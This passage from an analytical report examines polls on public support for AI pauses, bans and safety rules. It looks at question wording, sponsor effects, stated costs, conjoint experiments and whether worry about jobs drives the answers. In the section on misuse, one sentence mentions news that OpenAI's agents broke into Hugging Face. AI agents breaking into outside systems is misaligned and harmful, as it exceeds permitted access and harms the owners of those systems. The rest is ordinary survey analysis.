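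Bullock and colleagues did not make respondents choose a single policy, because they wanted to capture mixed preferences. Support for bans and support for merely slowing AI down had a correlation of 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Random error in both measures weakens the correlation, and the standard correction raises it to about 0.82. People who liked one policy therefore mostly liked the other, which is easier to explain if they were expressing a general attitude to AI than if they were weighing a ban against a slowdown.

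### Do campaigners get different answers?

Several of these polls come from groups that take positions on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute released its survey alongside its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI asked about policies it promotes. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that its mission is to educate policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organization that does advocacy. Verasight paid for its own poll. Neither Quinnipiac nor NatCen, a British social research organization, campaigns on AI.

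| Policy | Groups that campaign on AI | Pollsters that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A pause (United States, 2025) | 64%, Future of Life Institute | 67%, Verasight |
| Safety standards or heavy regulation (United States) | 73%, Future of Life Institute; 78%, AI Policy Institute | 86%, Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Regulation (Britain) | 87%, ControlAI | 72%, NatCen |

The American results show no sign of a sponsor effect. The two polls on a pause took place within about two months of each other, and the campaign group found slightly less support than the survey company, a difference small enough to be chance. The campaign group's question also set a harder condition for ending the pause, which may have lowered support by a few points. Quinnipiac found the highest support for standards, even though its question mentioned slower development.

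The 15-point British gap is large and in the direction we would expect from a sponsor effect. But NatCen's figure is for laws regulating the use of AI, which could mean anything from facial recognition to welfare decisions, while ControlAI asked about a safety regime for AI development. No pair of polls in the table used identical wording, so the figures in any row could reflect a modest sponsor effect.

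Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI also find that people worry about its pace, so the campaigners probably didn't manufacture that worry. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults thought in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

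Sponsors influence which questions people answer and which results make the headline. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, and its summary highlights the 64% who would hold back superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or forever. The AI Policy Institute wants oversight, and its report highlights that standards were more popular than a ban. Both results are true, and each suits its sponsor's position. News organizations also choose which results to highlight. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* has a subtitle citing the 30% who said "never", although the statement it covers calls for a conditional moratorium.

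A sponsor can also overstate a result. The Future of Life Institute writes that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure covers only people who want the technology developed as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette also counts people who would leave development to normal business processes as content with current conditions, and in its tables the combined group is 16% or 17%. (The firm's summary gives "just under 1-in-10" for expert-level AI, which doesn't match its tables.) The combined group is still a small minority, but it is about three times the 5% the Institute cites.

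### Support for prohibition, or for some control?

There are serious reasons to think these majorities do want a pause or a ban. They appear in two countries, in polls whose sponsors had different aims, and under several definitions of the technology. Verasight's poll let respondents say they were not sure, and twice as many said they were strongly in favor as chose that option. British respondents' support ranged from 87% for a safety regime to 60% for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, so they were not approving every proposal equally.

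The best evidence of majority support for a pause or a ban comes from a Future of Life Institute question that offered several positions on superhuman AI, not just full speed or none at all. On that question, 64% chose "never" or "not until it is proven safe", three times the share who picked a ban over standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. That ban was wider in scope, which probably explains much of the gap, since most people have never used superhuman AI and can do without it.

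The other reading is that people who think the government has done too little to control AI will tend to accept any proposal that promises more control than they have now, including a pause. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 68% of Americans said in June and July 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 22% said about the right amount and 8% too much. The 68% is almost exactly the share who support a pause or the Sanders-Casar proposal. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

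Some answers in the Future of Life Institute's survey suggest that support for a pause doesn't always reflect a settled preference. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with low scores, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. These may have been different people, but a group whose members had a settled preference for stopping AI would be unlikely to show so much support for unrestricted development.

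The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions support the second reading for a general halt to more powerful AI. Support for banning superhuman AI is much firmer, and the 30% who said "never" are a better estimate of committed support than the 68% who accepted the Sanders-Casar package. The 34% in between want a conditional moratorium, but a standard that required proof of safety before development might satisfy them just as well.

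Acceptance is still worth knowing about because members of Congress usually vote yes or no on one bill at a time, much as respondents do in a single-proposal question. These polls suggest that about two-thirds of voters would approve of passing a moratorium if it came to a vote and nothing else was on offer.

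## How far do wording, stated costs and arguments move the answers?

Most changes to the wording of an AI poll move the result by less than ten points, too little to overturn the majorities that pollsters usually find. Two kinds of change can reverse the result. The first is changing the alternative that respondents are offered. Support for the AI Policy Institute's ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. The second is describing the same bill so that it sounds like a different policy.

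Pollsters have tested a few of these influences by asking randomly assigned groups different questions. For the rest, we have to compare polls that differ in several ways at once, so those estimates are rougher.

### Endorsements and counterarguments

When a question names a proposal's backers, respondents who are new to the subject may be tempted to rely on the backers' judgment. On 3 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of those asked, 69% supported the pause, including 41% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed it.

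Respondents had heard about the letter's signatories and their fears but had heard no opposing arguments. To test whether this had swayed them, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment between 7 and 11 April, randomly assigning each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings.

| What respondents read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
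| The letter, then its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

Mentioning the letter raised support by four points. Adding the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, lowered it by one point. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but the experiment was too small to show that. With about 333 people per wording, the gap between two groups has a margin of error of at least ±7 points, so mentioning the letter could have added 11 points or nothing. A majority, 57%, supported a pause even without reading about the letter.

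The largest change was between two polls that asked the same endorsed question, which got 69% in the first and 61% in the second. The drop is probably too big to be chance. YouGov notes that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release. The preceding questions also differed. Respondents in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the second had considered nine possible causes of human extinction. AI may look less pressing after nuclear war and pandemics.

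Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit think tank, asked a more even-handed version of the question on 14 April. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter. They attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", whereas YouGov had attributed it to unnamed critics. They estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

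That is nine points less support than YouGov found with its balanced wording. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing is the reason, and it may explain about half of the gap. Opposition was five points higher than in YouGov's poll, which makes sense if respondents gave the critics more weight when the question described them as technology leaders too. The other four points went to people who took no side, and Elsey and Moss offered them a neutral answer that YouGov apparently did not. The two organizations also used different panels and statistical adjustments, so even five points is only a rough estimate of how much fairer wording reduced support for the pause.

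These polls are more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how many people want a pause now. They are still useful for showing how wording affects answers, because few later pollsters have asked about a pause in several ways within a few days.

### Does it matter whether people agree, support or choose?

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked in eight ways whether the government should test, review or set rules for advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

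| What respondents could favor | The alternative or objection | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing | It gives government too much influence and slows American AI | 59% | 23% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
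| Review similar to that for new drugs | "Light-touch" oversight | 68% | 20% |
| More focus on safety review | More focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| A bill requiring safety tests | Slower innovation, government control | 71% | 13% |
| Regulatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% |

The three questions that asked for support or opposition averaged 65%, and the five that asked people to choose between two approaches averaged 68%. Results within each format differed by much more than three points, so the format can't explain much of the range.

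The strength of the alternative probably explains more. Respondents read only a description of each option and its alternative, with no arguments about required review or guardrails. Guardrails beat no regulation by 70 points, while required review beat voluntary review by 43. People who want AI companies to do something about safety have a reason to consider voluntary review, but not to consider no regulation.

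Respondents may also have reacted to who seemed responsible for the policy. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose drug-style review, by 76% to 64%. But they were less likely to support government testing, by 56% to 65%, when the question described it as something the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Donald Trump heads that government, and 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of him. The 9-point gap on testing could be chance on its own, but the same Democrats were 12 points ahead of Republicans on drug-style review, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the reversal.

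The institute got its highest figures from three agree-or-disagree statements. Besides the 82% who wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. The last statement is double-barrelled, because a person could accept that the risk is serious and still not want Congress to deal with it.

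Survey researchers distrust this format because it invites acquiescence: agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and it feels more polite. We can work out how much this habit could matter. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and that without this habit they would have answered like everyone else. Then

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × true agreement

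Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is a serious problem when opinion is evenly divided, but it can't create a majority as large as the observed 82%. If 20% of respondents agreed with anything, true agreement would still be 77.5%, because most of those people would have agreed anyway. Nearly two-thirds of the sample would have to agree with anything to turn a true 50% into 82%.

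The questions that found 86% support for an off switch and 59% for government testing differed in policy, format and arguments, so the gap between them can't be treated as a wording effect. Respondents give up nothing by supporting an off switch, and it is hard to object to. Government testing involves an agency that many people distrust, and the question about it included an objection. To isolate the effect of format, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample about the same policy, presenting it as a statement to one half and as a choice to the other.

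### What will people give up for safety?

People who support safety rules in principle might support them less after hearing what they cost, so several pollsters have stated a cost in the question.

In 2025, Gallup asked American adults to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, and 9% chose speed. In the same survey, 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and American leadership.

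The wording slightly favored the rules. "Maintaining" rules sounds like leaving things as they are, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly about data security, which people can want for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

In December 2025, a Fox News poll stated the drawback of caution more sharply by giving competition with countries like China as the reason for speed, and eight in ten voters still preferred careful development. The pollsters drew their 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file, as Balara reported, so the result does not depend on people who volunteer for online panels. In May 2026, Fox News asked whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first, and voters chose protection by 80% to 19%, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank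 safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

The two Fox News totals match almost exactly, but the change of wording seems to have changed who agreed. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than voters 65 and over to favor the careful approach. In May, 66% of the younger group put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the older group. The two questions seem to have appealed to different concerns, with older voters caring more both about staying ahead of China and about protecting the public. Young voters may instead have changed their minds in five months, but that seems less likely.

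Rivalry with other countries does not always lead people to favor faster AI development, either. When the AI Policy Institute asked which goal should have priority in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. When the institute presented staying ahead of foreign competitors as a reason to avoid new reviews, 69% still wanted the government to focus on safety review.

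None of these pollsters asked a comparison group the same question without the drawback, so we can't know how much mentioning it reduced support. The drawbacks are also vague. "More slowly" could mean that a chatbot arrives three months late or that a drug comes too late for a relative. The questions also cover only the drawbacks of rules or of a careful approach. A moratorium would have much larger ones, and we can't tell from these results how many people would accept them.

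### Hearing both sides first

In an ordinary poll, people read a sentence or two about a policy before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to put them in the position of a policymaker. The program (2024) says its respondents read a briefing on the options and evaluate strong arguments for and against each one before making a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate review the material for accuracy and balance.

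In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation presented six proposals to 1,202 American adults. The most thoroughly argued one would require AI systems to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions about matters such as loans, hiring or medical coverage. The government or an approved third party would run the test, and a system that failed could not go into general use. Respondents read five arguments for this proposal and five against it, all printed in full in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

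Most people found both sides convincing. The arguments against testing convinced between 59% and 69%, and the arguments for it convinced between 77% and 84%. The most successful objection was that federal bureaucrats would build their own biases into the tests. In the end, 79% favored testing, so the share who found this objection convincing and favored the policy anyway was at least

69% + 79% − 100% = 48%

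But only 25% had found the objection *very* convincing, while 47% found the strongest argument for testing very convincing. That argument was about a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. People seem to have accepted that the critics had a point but decided that it mattered less than the case for testing.

Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70% gave it more than 5. So at least nine percentage points of the final 79% support came from people who found the proposal just tolerable at best.

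The Program for Public Consultation did not ask respondents for a recommendation before presenting the arguments, so this survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The program's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough comparison. In February 2026, the program asked roughly 2,000 adults about each of five of the same proposals without presenting any arguments.

| Proposal | In favor after arguments, 2025 | In favor without arguments, 2026 |
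|---|---|---|
| Testing before use in important decisions | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of systems already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) | 80% | 86% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| A treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 74% | 79% |

Support averaged 78% with the arguments and 80% without them. The differences on individual proposals have a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the lower support for deepfake labels and for the weapons treaty after the arguments could be real. But the surveys were six months apart, and the 2026 descriptions were shorter. Opinion can also shift that much over time. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support for the treaty fell from 81%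 to 74% between 2024 and 2025, although respondents had read arguments in both years.

A serious debate, then, seems to lower support for rules on how people use AI by a few points at most. The program has not published a test of a moratorium, so we don't know whether the same is true there. Two of its proposals are bans, but they cover particular uses, and a company could obey both while training ever more powerful models. Support for a moratorium might well fall further. The briefing compared AI testing with the testing of new drugs, which most people know and accept, but there is no equally familiar example of a government halting a whole technology until someone proves it safe.

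### Changing one feature at a time

The comparisons so far are between whole questions. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary each feature of a policy at random, so they can measure how much each one matters by itself.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries. Respondents saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal had a purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

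Because a computer assigned the features at random, proposals for safety were no more likely than proposals for innovation to come from governments or to be international. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the purpose itself. Lundgren and Tallberg found these effects on the chance that respondents would choose a proposal:

- Safety instead of innovation raised it by 12.5 percentage points.
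- Government authorities instead of technology firms raised it by 2.9 points.
- International instead of national rules raised it by 2.9 points.

The first figure understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the choice. An effect of 12.5 points means that people chose about 56% of all safety proposals and 44% of all innovation proposals. To reach 56% overall, safety must have won about 61% of the pairs in which the purposes differed:

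0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%

The same calculation for the United States gives about 65%, a clear preference but much weaker than the 80% that Gallup and Fox News found. One probable reason is that the proposal for innovation was also a form of regulation, so respondents could choose it without giving up rules. They also had two other features to weigh. Inattention probably matters less, because the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the 39% of respondents who had failed an attention check. The Gallup and Fox News majorities may be partly due to how unattractive a race for speed sounds.

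The effects also differ greatly between countries. In this table, a negative number means that people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
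| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The safety effects in India and China are too small to distinguish from zero with confidence. American findings about safety and speed may therefore carry over to Britain and Germany, but they may not hold everywhere.

The Chinese results also show why question format matters in international comparisons. Respondents chose between proposals and also rated each one from 1 to 7, and Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to different habits in using rating scales. Like acquiescence, such habits can make a country look more enthusiastic than it is, but they can't affect a forced choice because respondents can't favor both proposals.

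Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, regardless of its content. The random design cancels out this order effect, but an ordinary poll with a fixed order does not. If the AI Policy Institute always listed guardrails after the ban, the same tendency would have lowered support for guardrails by a few points.

American support for international AI rules varies widely with the form of the question. In the Program for Public Consultation's February 2026 survey, which offered no arguments, 77% favored working toward a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Support was 55% when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that they could hold America back while China carried on. When Fox News made voters choose, Balara reported that 51% preferred coordinating with other countries and 49% preferred acting independently. The questions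 describe different policies, so the 26-point range is not purely an effect of wording. But we would expect this order if many Americans like the idea of cooperation and don't feel strongly about it, which would also explain the near-zero effect in the conjoint experiment.

The eight possible proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment were all ways of regulating AI. Respondents were not offered a ban, a pause or no regulation. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the middle of the scale. The experiment is good evidence about which rules people prefer, but it doesn't show whether they would rather have a moratorium.

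### How one bill won and lost

In 2024, pollsters got opposite answers about California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI models to test them for safety, and made developers liable if a model caused a catastrophe and they had not taken appropriate precautions.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) described the bill in roughly those terms in July and gave arguments from both sides. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favor and 20% opposed. After critics complained about earlier polls on the bill, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. Support was no lower with the joint wording, at more than six in ten voters, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

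A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor of the bill, 46% opposed and 26% neutral. As The American Prospect reported, respondents read that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that burdensome regulations like this one could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language about financial penalties.

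Support was 31 points lower than in the institute's July poll, and a 39-point lead for the bill had become an 18-point lead against it. The neutral answer may explain some of the fall in support, but it can't explain why opposition more than doubled.

Both polls mentioned harm to small companies. The institute presented it as a concern of the bill's opponents, which respondents could weigh against the other side's case. The Chamber included fines for small startups in its description of the law. People tend to treat an argument as one side's opinion and a description as fact, so mentioning a cost probably lowers support far more when it is in the description. The Chamber's description also made a law about catastrophes sound like a law about startups and paperwork. If it had been accurate and complete, 28% might have been a fair measure of support for the bill.

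This fits the rest of the evidence. Endorsements, counterarguments and full briefings moved support by a few points when respondents could still recognize the policy. The result reversed when respondents were in effect judging a different policy, or when the alternative changed, as with the AI Policy Institute's ban. It is therefore usually more important to check headlines about a "ban" or "safety standards" against the description respondents read than to check whether they saw a counterargument.

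Majorities for safety rules have held up in more of these tests than majorities for a moratorium. Most people still supported rules when questions raised slower development or competition with China and, for some uses of AI, when they were given a full set of opposing arguments. The best randomized evidence on a pause is still YouGov's April 2023 experiment, which showed each wording to about 333 people and asked about a pause of only six months.

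## Are people answering about jobs rather than loss of control?

Worry about jobs explains part of the support for restrictions, but probably less than a skeptic might suspect. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and people who worry about this have a reason to want restrictions even if they have never thought about misalignment. But the age groups most worried about jobs are not the ones most eager to slow AI down. Pollsters have mostly measured people's worries one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much support each one accounts for.

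### How one worry can look like another

Suppose a poll finds that people who worry about AI escaping human control are much more likely to support a pause. Job worry could produce this pattern even if worry about control doesn't lead people to support one. A call-center worker who expects a chatbot to replace her may support a pause to keep her job. If a pollster then asks whether she worries about AI getting out of control, she may say yes because she dislikes where the technology is going, without having misalignment in mind. Job worry would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause (worry about control) and the outcome (support for a pause).

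In a hypothetical example, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they worry about jobs, whether they worry about misalignment, and whether they support a pause.

| Invented group | People | Support a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about jobs and misalignment | 400 | 300 (75%) |
| Worried about jobs only | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Worried about misalignment only | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| Worried about neither | 400 | 120 (30%) |

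If the pollster ignores job worry, misalignment worry seems to matter a lot:

Worried about misalignment: (300 + 35) / 500 = 67% support a pause

Not worried about misalignment: (70 + 120) / 500 = 38% support a pause

Support is 29 points higher among people worried about misalignment than among everyone else. The gap is only 5 points both among people who worry about jobs (75% against 70%) and among those who don't (35% against 30%). The other 24 points arise because 80% of the people worried about misalignment also worry about jobs, compared with 20% of everyone else.

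Dividing respondents by job worry gives the right answer only if that worry comes first. Some people may first fear very powerful AI and then conclude that their jobs are at risk too. For them, dividing by job worry would remove part of the effect the pollster wants to measure. A general dislike of technology could also cause all three answers.

### How common is worry about jobs?

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Five percent expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference, and 14% were not sure.

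The Quinnipiac University Poll, which calls random phone numbers, recorded a faster rise. In March 2026, 70% of its 1,397 respondents thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025.

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of workers worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 51% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about jobs that they or their families depend on. A poll that measured only personal job worry would therefore miss many people who expect AI to harm other people's jobs.

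AP-NORC asked about jobs and control in the same survey in September 2026. About eight in ten adults said that protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control, Labow reports. At least six in ten must therefore have given both answers:

80% + 80% − 100% = 60%

This overlap makes the two motives hard to separate. At most about 20% of adults, or some 430 of the 2,140 people sampled, rated human control that highly without also rating workers that highly. The comparison a researcher most needs depends on this small group and on the people who put workers first and care less about control.

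### Questions that ask about both at once

Some pollsters have combined the two worries in one question, so later analysis cannot separate them. In January 2024, Verasight told respondents that some people want to speed up AI development because it will make our lives better and our economies richer, while others want to slow it down because it "poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47% of respondents chose the slower side of a seven-point scale, 24% chose the faster side, and the rest chose the middle. A truck driver worried about automation and a researcher worried about misalignment would both have chosen the slower side.

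The AI Policy Institute similarly combined protections against extreme risks with protections for workers in the guardrails option of its question about local data centers. Someone who wanted only the protections for workers had good reason to choose that option.

The institute's pairings on more powerful AI did not have this problem. The guardrails dealt with bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and would not have saved anyone's job. The ban would at least have delayed more capable systems that might replace people. Respondents who were thinking mainly about jobs should therefore have leaned toward the ban, but respondents overall preferred standards by three to one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people were answering about jobs. The result isn't conclusive, because today's systems can already replace some workers, and a hurried respondent may have read "guardrails"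 as protection in general.

### Do people who worry about jobs want more restrictions?

On average, people are answering about jobs. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict its use. The analysis does not divide respondents by any other worry, so confounding could partly explain this link.

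The May 2026 YouGov poll suggests how large such a link could be, although for pessimism about AI's long-term effects and not for policy. Among people who were very worried about jobs their families depend on, 74% were pessimistic, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all. Overall, 51% were pessimistic. If job worry caused all of these differences, removing it would lower pessimism to 35%, so it would account for 16 of the 51 points, or a little under a third. But some of the remaining 35% may be worried about other people's jobs, which this question did not cover.

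Differences by age, however, suggest that job worry isn't the main reason people want AI slowed down. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about jobs they rely on, a larger share than among older adults. Yet they were the least likely to say that AI is moving too fast, at 64%, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. The March Quinnipiac University Poll also found that young people were the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% of Generation Z expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. If job worry were the main reason, we would expect young adults to be the most likely to want AI slowed down, so something else must matter more for older people. But these comparisons could hide a real effect of job worry, because young people use AI more and may like it better for that reason.

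Party differences fit the jobs explanation better. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 50% of Democratic workers and 32% of Republican workers worried about their jobs or hours. In the full sample, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though that gap could also reflect Democrats' dislike of Donald Trump.

Worry about jobs and concern about AI have not always risen together. The share of adults who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, job pessimism rose by 14 points and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11, but the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by only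 5. That last share was already 69%, so it had less room to grow. Still, it looks as if many people who recently began to worry about jobs already wanted more regulation.

### What happens when people hear that jobs will disappear?

Correlations like these can't show what causes what. An experiment can, if researchers choose at random who hears about job losses. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a preregistered experiment of this kind in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement:

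- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers from automation and AI.
- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Readers had to correctly answer questions about the statement before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments for their answer. Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows the difference from that group in percentage points.

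| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

Talk of job losses increased demand for government action, but it had a larger effect on the reasons people gave. Even if everyone persuaded by the pessimistic statement mentioned jobs, about 5% of respondents must also have started mentioning jobs without changing their view on intervention. Three paragraphs from an invented politician were enough to change people's stated reasons, which is a reason not to take them too literally.

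The effect on particular policies was less clear. Respondents chose from nine policies, including a tax on robots, stronger regulation of AI and social media, and higher unemployment benefits. All three statements raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies by similar, small amounts. Since the optimistic statement also had this effect, the prediction of job losses can't have been the only cause. Reading about the subject may have been enough to raise support.

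The effects had disappeared about two months later, when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again. They found no differences between the groups, either in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen between the two surveys, so respondents had other things to think about.

These modest effects could mean that job worry has little influence on what people want from government. They could also mean that most people were already worried, since 66% of those who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If so, people would learn little from another prediction of job losses, and the experiment would understate how much of the existing demand depends on worry about jobs. The optimistic statement is the better test because it was meant to reduce that worry, but it lowered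 mentions of job losses by only about three points, so it didn't reduce the worry much. Battiston and colleagues also didn't offer respondents a pause, a ban or safety standards, so the effect of job worry on support for those policies is still unknown.

A threat to a person's own job may matter more than a speech about the economy. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of AI performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that mentioning job replacement increased support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology.

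Telling people that AI will threaten jobs sooner seems to make little difference to how worried they are. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told random groups of Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people told the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date.

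Campaigners who fear loss of control may still have an incentive to talk about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe) did worst in every demographic group. If campaigns act on this result, more of the people they recruit will support restrictions because of jobs. It is less certain that talking about jobs works, because the pessimistic statement about jobs in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

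### Misuse and distrust of companies

People may also be answering about human misuse of AI, rather than about jobs or loss of control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Only a third put autonomous AI first even though the interviews took place two months after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The interviews ran from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

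In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 25% of adults must have had that concern and also worried more about human misuse:

73% + 52% − 100% = 25%

Some of these people may fear both dangers. Others may have imagined a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, since the question did not specify how AI might threaten survival. The 73% therefore does not measure worry about misalignment.

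Loss of control also seems to come second when the alternative is economic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reported in July 2026 that voters asked which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, leaned toward economic disruption. But CBS News found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many people seem to have that worry without ranking it first, so asking people to choose between worries can make a common one look rare.

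Distrust of AI companies is harder to separate from the other motives because people often distrust the companies over jobs or power. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% did not have much. A May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that, compared with past years, more people expect AI to reduce jobs and fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly.

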